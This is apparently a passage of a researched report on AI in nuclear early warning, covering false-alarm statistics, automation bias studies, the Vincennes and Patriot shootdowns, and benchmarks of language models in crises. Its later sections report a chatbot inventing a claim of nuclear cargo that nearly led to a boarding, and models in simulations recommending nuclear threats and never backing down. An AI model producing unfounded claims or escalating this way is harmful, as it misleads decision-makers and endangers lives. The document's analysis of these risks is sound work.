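The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. New satellites, retrained software or a different missile threat can change the error rate, and strictly speaking the count should then start again. No military would leave its software unchanged for 30 years to collect statistics, and doing so would be unwise because known faults would go unfixed.

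NORAD's figures show how hard even a short record is to interpret. NORAD held two threat assessment conferences in each year from 1978 to 1980 and none from 1981 to 1983. By the rule of three, the three clean years show that the rate had fallen below one a year. But Marsh says that NORAD had also changed its procedure, so that its commander would probably not call a conference unless the sensor site confirmed the threat. The number of conferences may therefore have fallen more than the number of false signals. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s, so outsiders cannot follow the trend further.

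Commanders can also read too much into a good record. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress that in two years and three months he had never lost contact with the nuclear force, and that this showed how resilient the system was (quoted in Hayes 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*). By the rule of three, his record shows only that such failures happened less than about 1.3 times a year. Barrett and colleagues mention such a failure in 2010, when 50 American land-based missiles lost contact with their controllers for 45 minutes.

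Communications are at least easy to test often. Under the rules that Hayes analyses, 99 per cent connectivity is satisfactory for some of the radio links to the missile silos, and anything below 96 per cent is unacceptable. If each test is a fair sample, 300 in a row without a failure would show a failure rate below 1 per cent. The military can therefore measure much of its ability to deliver an order, which is the "always" half of its "always/never" requirement. Hayes complains that the official calculations assume a valid order and ignore the possibility that someone issued it by mistake. Many of the statistical thresholds and results are secret, and Hayes found no public account of how STRATCOM would assess the reliability of AI.

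Software that sorts tracks can also be tested many times quickly, since it handles thousands of tracks a month, but few of those tracks are real launches. If launches were as rare in the trial of the Space Force's filter as they are in use, the roughly 100,000 tracks included only about 83. Although the filter discarded none of them, by the rule of three the true rate of discarded launches could still be as high as 3.6 per cent. A large attack would still be visible if the software lost 3.6 per cent of its missiles at random, but the crew might see nothing if the software failed on one new type of missile and the enemy fired only that type.

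Stricter targets take much longer. Showing that fewer than one false track in a million reaches a commander would require the system to process three million without an error. At 6,500 potential missile events a month, this would take 38 years. Engineers could run recorded or simulated tracks through new software in a few days, but neither can substitute for a real attack. No real nuclear missile attack has ever tested the system, so the rule of three gives no limit on the chance of missing one.

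### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

Analysts can divide the path to a disaster into steps and estimate the chance of each, rather than wait centuries to observe how often the disaster happens. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman notes that engineers already do this for nuclear power and spaceflight, but he considers it much harder to apply to nuclear deterrence.

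Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's data on false alarms in a model of the American and Soviet warning systems. They concluded that if the superpowers were ready to launch on warning, a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. They did not estimate how often such a crisis would happen, so their figure is not a yearly risk of war.

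A simplified calculation shows where a number like this can come from, and how heavily it depends on the time leaders have to decide. In 1983 NORAD held 255 conferences about possible threats, which is about 21 in a 30-day crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume that officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve such an alarm, but sometimes take much longer. Under their formula, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5). If leaders had 12 minutes, about 3 per cent of alarms would outlast the deadline, and the chance of at least one doing so during the crisis would be 49 per cent. If they had 20 minutes, that chance would fall to 7 per cent.

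The error rate also depends on what counts as a false alarm. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference about a possible threat and for assuming that a launch would be automatic if officers ran out of time. Marsh was right that these choices make war look too likely. From 1977 to 1983, only six alarms led to a threat assessment conference and none led to a missile attack conference. Marsh also attributed the rising number of conferences partly to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling them.

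Barrett and colleagues made the most detailed public estimate. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that can lead to a failure. In simplified form, each branch multiplies three quantities:

yearly rate of war = serious false alarms a year × chance that each one reaches the leaders × chance that they launch

The model has separate branches for calm periods and crises, and adds their results. It includes American and Russian mistakes, and nuclear terrorism that looks like an attack by the other country. Each uncertain input has a range of values. For example, the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis ranges from 0 to 6 per cent, with 2 per cent most likely, and a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. A computer drew values from these ranges 10,000 times.

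| When leaders might launch | Mean yearly chance of war | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In calm periods or crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in crises | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The highest value is 350 times the lowest in the first range and 5,000 times the lowest in the second. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. They also checked their estimates against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, when there was no inadvertent nuclear war between the two countries. At 95 per cent confidence, that record rules out only a yearly chance above 8 per cent. It is consistent with every figure in the table, but it would also be consistent with an estimate of one in a billion.

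The chance that leaders launch is the weakest input. Barrett and colleagues explain in their appendix that they had no relevant cases for a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 per cent. For calm periods they had one case, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, when Russia did not launch. With that single case, their formula gives an average launch probability of one in three. This is a consistent way to represent ignorance, but it provides very little information about how presidents would act, and a sceptic could reasonably choose a figure hundreds of times lower.

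The Russian half of the model also rests on little evidence. It assumes that Soviet and Russian warning systems work much like the American one and produce false alarms at the American rates of 1977 to 1983. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, which may be enough to list the worst cases but not to estimate a yearly rate. If he is also right that the Soviet Union had no plan to launch on warning in 1983, the model overstates the danger for at least part of the period it covers.

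Other assumptions could make the estimates too low. The model includes only some of the ways a false alarm could lead to war, and it treats false alarms and crises as unrelated unless it specifies a link. A real crisis would probably bring more missile movements, jamming and damaged sensors, and so more false alarms when leaders were most ready to believe them.

Two broader estimates are near 1 per cent a year. Barrett and colleagues cite an earlier one by Hellman for the failure of nuclear deterrence from all causes. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, put the chance of nuclear war over 66 years above 50 per cent, or just over 1 per cent a year. Both include wars that start deliberately, so they do not confirm a figure for false alarms alone. They may also agree partly because everyone is working from the same short history without a nuclear war. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic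 Risk* describes such assessments as largely based on intuition, with answers anywhere from zero to certainty. The research organisation RAND found that the United States did not appear to have any consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

A lower false-alarm rate in Barrett and colleagues' model could represent better software. The estimated risk would fall, but proportionally less than the rate. Fewer past false alarms would mean less evidence that officers stop them before they reach the leaders, so the model would assign each new one a higher chance of getting through.

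## Why is a machine's mistake hard to recognise in a crisis?

Real crews may stop a smaller share of false alarms when these become rarer, as Barrett and colleagues' model implies, because officers who seldom see a machine go wrong get little practice at recognising its mistakes. If the machine relies on a learned model, its mistakes may also look just like its correct answers.

### A fault with no broken part

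After the June 1980 alarms, engineers could reproduce the error and trace it to one faulty circuit. Officers had rejected the data long before that because the numbers made no sense as an attack.

A neural network has no equivalent of that circuit. Its answers depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training has set. There may be millions of them, and a large share contribute a little to each answer. A tiny invented example shows why a wrong answer does not point to a wrong number. Suppose software rates the suddenness and brightness of a hot spot from 0 to 1, then calculates

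launch score = 3 × suddenness + 2 × brightness

and raises an alert if the result is above 4. A patch of glare that rates 0.9 on both scores 4.5, which is a false alarm. A real launch behind thin cloud, with a suddenness of 1 and a brightness of 0.6, scores 4.2, which is a correct alert. Engineers could prevent the false alarm by lowering the first parameter from 3 to 2, which cuts the score for glare to 3.6. But the launch would then score only 3.2, and the software would miss it.

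Both parameters help the software classify other recordings, so neither is broken. Engineers might find settings that work for both cases. Because the network has millions of parameters, they would normally retrain it and then test whether it had become worse at anything else. That takes far longer than a crew has during an alarm.

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, writes that a neural network's decisions are hard to understand and that engineers cannot necessarily replicate them. Engineers can usually replicate a decision if they have kept the exact sensor recording and the same version of the network, but during an alarm the recordings keep changing. If the light shifts slightly and the network's next score falls below the alert threshold, the alert stops, and the crew cannot tell whether a missile's engine has burned out or an error has gone away.

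Hand-written software can also fail even when no part is broken, as the Soviet program did in 1983. But investigators can read its rules afterwards and find the one that let the false signal through.

### What a score or an explanation can tell a crew

On Blair's timetable, American crews have three minutes to report their confidence in a warning. A model's confidence score may be high even when the recording is of a kind the model handles badly.

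Designers can add an explanation to the score. One common method hides each part of an image in turn and highlights the parts whose removal changes the score most. If the highlighted area is the edge of a cloud or a group of faulty pixels, the crew has good reason to doubt the result. Such a display might have exposed the weakness in Shaya's vehicle networks, which relied heavily on the ground around the vehicles.

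An explanation of the machine's score would help much less if the false signal resembled a launch. In the invented example, a complete and accurate explanation would say that suddenness adds 2.7 points to the score for glare and brightness adds 1.8. An officer who read this would look at the screen, see a sudden, bright object, and probably feel reassured that the warning was right. But the officer also needs to know what else could look sudden and bright, and the calculation does not include that information.

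A language model's written explanations are even less dependable. The model can write a fluent justification for a classifier's result without access to the classifier's calculation. When it explains its own answer, it may leave out something that influenced that answer. Three minutes is not enough to check for either problem, and Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation.

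Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can even increase misplaced trust in a system, especially among people who know little about AI, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?* Citing a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, they report that the best designs push people to question a result and verify it independently.

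### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. It can lead someone to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing about a real danger because the machine has given no alert.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice in a military task. They recruited about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using a guide to its distinguishing features. They began with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft that was partly obscured.

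After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether the advice was right. They also described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. The estimated chance that someone would switch after advice from an AI rose with their background in AI up to a point, then fell. The table gives this chance for people with the least background, those at the peak, and those with the most.

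| Measure of AI background | Least | Peak | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little are overconfident in it, and people who know more have learned its limits. The last claim is plausible but rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

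The table does not show error rates, because switching after correct advice is the right decision. A separate analysis comes closer to measuring good judgement. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI switched to the right answer in about half of their switches after AI advice, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot.

People who were better at the task itself were also less likely to switch their answers after advice from an AI. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25 per cent of the time. By analogy, officers who can read infrared data themselves should be better able to challenge a classifier than officers who have only learned to operate it.

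Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. They analysed only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong advice from an AI in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9 per cent. When only the rounds with wrong advice are counted, and the results are adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

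This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be part of the reason. But the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the groups differ in more than training. The cadets were also students doing a short exercise for a little course credit, without the fear or fatigue of a real crisis.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet already agreed with the correct advice and had no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, which comes to about 520 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516.

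Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly passed extensive testing, but in only 4.6 per cent when testing was unfinished. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the tests resemble the conditions of use. But if a warning system had passed thousands of peacetime tests, the same habit would lead officers to trust it in a war that none of those tests covered.

People can become less careful supervisors when a system performs well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Experience does not always prevent such errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* mentions a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to overlook problems that the automation had not reported.

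### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong reading

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report and his superiors' comments on it appear in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

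The Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the aircraft accurately throughout. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the boats.

Two errors led the crew to mistake an airliner for a fighter. Aircraft carry transponders that reply to radio queries with a code, and Flight 655 sent a civilian code throughout its flight. But a crewman querying the aircraft left his equipment pointed at the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds after it had flown on. He apparently picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground, and he reported an Iranian F-14. Aegis never attached that code to the airliner's track.

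Then, in the last minute, a crewman began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The aircraft was climbing, and his own display showed its altitude. The officer responsible for air defence passed the report to Rogers without checking the display in front of him. He later said he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. Navy medical specialists suggested that the crewman had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

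Some people did have doubts, but these did not change Rogers's decision. One officer on the Vincennes stood up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the comment. On the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, the captain judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship, and two of the crew remembered identifying it as a pilgrimage flight.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching and did not answer warnings. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis.

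Aegis supplied a correct altitude and civilian code before the shootdown, but the crew gave Rogers a different account of both. Kahn and colleagues describe the shootdown as a case of people rejecting a correct machine, and say that Aegis had identified a civilian airliner. The inquiry does not support their account. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that identifying them remained a matter for human judgement.

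The false account was then passed further up the chain of command. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first announced that the aircraft had been diving and outside its usual air corridor, and Fogarty later found that both statements were wrong. A president in a warning conference would likewise hear a commander's description rather than see the sensor data, so the briefing could be wrong even if the sensor was accurate.

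### The Patriot batteries: a wrong classification that crews trusted

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies radar tracks and can launch interceptors automatically. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both airmen. The computer had first misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft's symbol appeared to be coming straight at the battery.

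According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the programmed description of such missiles was very broad because it had to cover models from all over the world. A Tornado descending to land matched it. The aircraft's transponder had probably lost power without alerting the Tornado's crew, so it did not reply when the battery queried it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had limited information about other aircraft in the area.

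The crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had done little to teach them to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's flight path changed.

After this, commanders added a human check. Batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes this change in *Patriot Wars*. Soon afterwards, radio interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.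 There was no missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

The second look failed because the officer did not know, or had forgotten under pressure, what the order would do. An army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand for not stopping the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the army had trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles because its crews fired at all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended and probably hit every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, or more than 4,500 for each of those missiles. Automatic operation made sense for a heavy missile attack but was badly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

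Hawley traces the crews' trust back to the 1991 Gulf War, when apparent success against Iraqi missiles made the army complacent despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against using the automatic mode in this way, but the army went on to reduce its crews' experience and training. A general later asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at watching a machine that rarely requires them to act, and he considers the system fully automatic in practice if the crew lacks proper training.

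People wrote the rules that Patriot's classifier used, so the British investigators could identify one description as too broad. If the classifier had instead been trained on data, they could still have confirmed that it mistook a descending Tornado for a missile, but they would have had no written description to correct.

### When crews stop believing alarms

Too many false alarms can also lead crews to dismiss a real warning. No nuclear warning crew has faced a real attack, so the evidence for this danger is indirect. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people trusted a normally reliable system less after it failed.

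In its daily work, a warning crew is also usually right to disbelieve a track. With 1,200 false tracks for each real missile, a person who called every track false would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. If software removed 80 per cent of the false tracks, that person would still be right 99.6 per cent of the time. Feedback on ordinary days therefore does little to prepare a crew for a real missile. Filtering reduces the workload, but real threats would still be too rare to feel normal.

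Operators who doubt a system may still act on its false alarms. The Register (2004), quoting a CBS report, describes Patriot operators in Iraq who saw incoming missiles that did not exist and wondered whether a target was real or generated by the computer. Spurious tracks were thus a known problem, but crews elsewhere in the same war still fired on two of them. An operator may know that some alarms are false but be unable to tell which.

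Trying to avoid missing a real attack can also make a crew more likely to fire by mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew did not fire at the aircraft. The navy then revised its rules to stress that captains need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the memory of the Stark among the influences on Rogers, whose ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner 14 months later.

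### Is a human check enough?

Officials often answer worries about AI in nuclear warning by promising that people will stay in control. The Cold War record gives this promise some support, because officers recognised every serious false alarm in time, but they knew that the equipment they were supervising was unreliable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old system produces ten serious false alarms in a decade and that officers catch nine of them. New software prevents eight of the ten. If officers trust it so much that they catch only one of the remaining two, one false alarm still gets through, and the leaders are no safer than they were with the old system. If officers still caught nine in ten, the danger would fall by 80 per cent. The benefit of better software therefore depends on whether officers keep checking alarms as carefully when false ones become rare.

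In 1983, Petrov doubted the satellite warning partly because the system was new. An officer whose system had run for 15 years without a serious false alarm would not have that reason. The officer would have to explain why this record was a poor guide to how the system performs in the present conditions. That argument may be sound, but it would be hard to make to a commander in three minutes.

Petrov also thought that the Americans would hardly start a war with a handful of missiles. That reason does not depend on the age of the system, but it only helps when a false alarm shows few missiles. Suppose one real attack in 100 would begin with so few, while half of all false alarms show so few. Seeing a handful then lowers the odds of a real attack by a factor of 50. But if half of real attacks would involve hundreds of missiles and only one false alarm in 100 shows that many, seeing hundreds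 raises the odds by the same factor. By Petrov's reasoning, an officer should have believed the 1,400 missiles on NORAD's screens in 1979. A model that mistook burning debris for warheads could produce a similar display.

A later officer may also find a small attack more believable than Petrov did. A country with few missiles could not launch hundreds, and an enemy might fire only a few at command centres to prevent a response.

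Petrov's crew could also check the alarm against the satellite's picture, just as officers in 1979 and 1980 could check their alarms against the sensors' own data. This kind of check can expose a false alarm from a trusted system as well as from a new one, if the crew can still see the separate data and has time to look.

Even so, a learned model could weaken it. One reason to install such a model is that it can detect launches too faint for people to see. If it reports a launch and the officer sees nothing in the picture, the officer can't tell from the picture whether the model has detected a faint launch or raised a false alarm. The officer would have to wait for radar, which on Blair's timetable begins to report only as the president's briefing ends.

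A later officer might still have a version of Petrov's first reason for doubt, that the system was new. Engineers retrain and update software, so most of a 15-year record may come from models that are no longer running. An officer who knew that the current model had been in service for three weeks could fairly call it new.

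## What happens when language models interpret intelligence in a crisis?

Analysts now use language models, AI systems trained to produce text, to help write intelligence reports. A mistake in a report could affect nuclear warning even if the model has no connection to a satellite. An officer who doubts a satellite warning can wait for radar data, but there is often no second sensor to check a written report against. If NORAD still gives strategic intelligence as much weight as it did in Blair's account, a false report combined with a false alarm from one sensor could produce a high-confidence warning.

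### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The claim came from a chatbot. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used it to examine intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

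CNN's four anonymous sources all said the military moved towards an operation against the ship, according to Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

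This intelligence report was about a cargo ship. It did not come from an early-warning sensor and contained no claim that an attack was under way, and no published account suggests that any nuclear forces changed their readiness. Officers also had more time than the half hour a missile's flight would have left them, because a ship moves slowly.

One source said the report "almost started a war". Whether that is true depends on how China would have interpreted a boarding, which nobody can know. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the operation ended before any action on the water and that the ship continued its voyage. It calls the result a misuse of resources, but one that could have led to a wider conflict in the wrong circumstances.

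### How the false claim gained credibility

The claim looked more reliable at each stage, although nobody had added any evidence for it. The chatbot drew a single conclusion from public information and classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications. Unless such an answer shows its sources, a reader cannot tell which parts come from an intercepted message, which from the manifest and which from the model alone.

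The analyst then passed the conclusion on. It is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced a mistaken interpretation, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. The second use of AI hid the weakness further. It put the finding into the format of an official report, which military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

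Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing. By the time aircraft were in the air, an officer who had just joined the operation might reasonably have assumed that someone had already verified the report.

Bayes' rule shows how little the later stages should have counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a ship on this route carrying such components are one to 1,000. The chatbot reports them on every ship that has them and on one in 100 ships that do not. Its answer then raises the odds to one to ten, a probability of about 9 per cent. Formatting the answer as an official report should not change the odds, because the software would format true and false claims alike. But a commander who assumed that the analyst had checked the report carefully might multiply the odds by 20 and put the probability at 67 per cent.

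Officials discovered the error by checking the information behind the report, as officers had done in 1979 and 1980. But a well-written report in the usual format contains no strange numbers, like those of June 1980, to make readers suspicious, and it is not clear why the officials checked.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the model was under direct human supervision. An analyst chose the question, read the answer and decided to circulate it, so a person was in control when the error entered the system. People also caught the error, but only after the first human check had failed and the military had begun to act. The incident fits Shanahan's warning that AI, even outside the nuclear command system, may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders.

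### What is still unknown

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Accounts of CNN's report also differ on how the chatbot obtained the classified data. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst entered it, while Ynet describes a system that itself combined public information with signals intelligence from government databases. If Ynet is right, the chatbot was probably a government tool. It still might not have been more accurate than a commercial one, since a former senior official told CNN that government tools are not necessarily very different.

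CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The cargo matters for judging the mistake. If the manifest listed furniture, for example, the chatbot made the claim up, but a human analyst might have drawn the same conclusion from a manifest listing machine parts that a nuclear programme could also use.

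There is no official account of the incident. In Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026), an unnamed Pentagon official neither confirmed nor denied it and declined to discuss particular reports or plans, but said that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day and is committed to verifying all intelligence rigorously. China had not commented when the story appeared. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Feng (2026) quotes a Fudan University scholar who saw a danger in putting speed before verification.

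US Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have called for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate military AI failures. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that their letter also cited a strike on Minab, in Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The senators want standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No findings seem to be public yet.

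For now, the story rests on four anonymous people and one news organisation. Their accounts agree on the main events and the Pentagon has not disputed them, so the incident probably happened much as CNN described it. It is harder to say how unusual it was. One source told CNN that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and others said that analysts were under pressure to produce reports faster. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Most of these were presumably routine, but if even one in a million led to a serious false report, there would have been at least ten.

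### Simulated crises

Researchers can learn more about how models usually behave by running the same crisis many times. This work began in 2024 with studies that put language models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, and a few occasionally used nuclear weapons.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of Kenneth Payne's 2026 simulation, in which newer models led opposing states through a crisis over several turns. The models' behaviour fitted several classic theories of strategy, but the norm against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them. Threats were more likely to make the other side escalate than give way. Under pressure, the models sometimes reduced their violence, but they never made concessions or withdrew. This behaviour would be especially dangerous in a crisis that began with a mistake,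 because ending it might require one side to back down over something that had never happened.

Jensen and colleagues, who work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested single decisions instead of whole crises. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They based these on research into real crises but removed the details that would identify a particular case. Each escalation scenario asks what a nuclear-armed country should do, and offers five options:

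- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

The researchers then varied each scenario by changing the country and adding sentences about the danger it faced, which produced 9,514 prompts in total. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

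Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation responses, and Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often. Responses recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent, but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent.

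A model's restraint in a crisis did not predict its answers on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

### Different answers to the same question

The models' answers often changed when the same prompt was repeated. The table shows how often all five of a model's answers to an escalation prompt matched, and how often they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations.

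| Model | All five answers the same | Nuclear in some runs, non-nuclear in others |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Some of this variation comes from how the researchers ran the models. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and software then picks one partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, so the software picked each piece of text with the probability the model gave it. A lower setting would make the answers more repeatable, but if a model gave almost equal probabilities to a nuclear threat and a conventional one, that repeatability would only hide how close the choice was.

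The researchers also shuffled the options each time, because models can favour an answer for its place in the list. Position had little effect overall in the escalation scenarios. Models chose each of the five positions between about 17 and 23 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected if position made no difference.

An official who asks a model only once would not see how much its answers vary. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in one run out of five, on average, asking once would usually produce a more restrained answer. But an official who already favoured a threat and asked five times would have a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one answer in support (1 − 0.8⁵).

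A model's answers can be consistent without being good. Gemini was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often. Five matching answers from one model are also not five independent opinions.

### The effect of wording

A staff officer who consults a model in a crisis has to describe the situation to it, and the description can affect the model's advice. To test this, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the situation threatened the country's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Recommendations of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

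Changing the country had a larger effect. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise the same. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. For example, Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

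The difference could still encourage a misreading. If an analyst asked a model to predict what North Korea would do, and the model relied on the same associations, it might make an ambiguous movement of North Korean missiles seem more threatening than an identical movement elsewhere. The benchmark tested recommendations, not predictions, so this is an inference from its results.

Jensen and colleagues cite two other studies that found similar effects. In one, by Shrivastava and colleagues, rewording a military crisis or running it again changed the models' decisions. In the other, by Touchent, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An ally that translated a briefing before giving it to a model might therefore get different advice from the same facts.

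### Would a model recognise a mistake?

These experiments provide little evidence on how models treat accidents and false alarms. The scenarios contain some deliberate ambiguity, but the benchmark's main results do not separate crises that begin with a mishap from the rest. The five options do not include asking for more information, which is often the best response to a doubtful warning. A model that favoured checking first would probably have had to choose "no escalation" instead.

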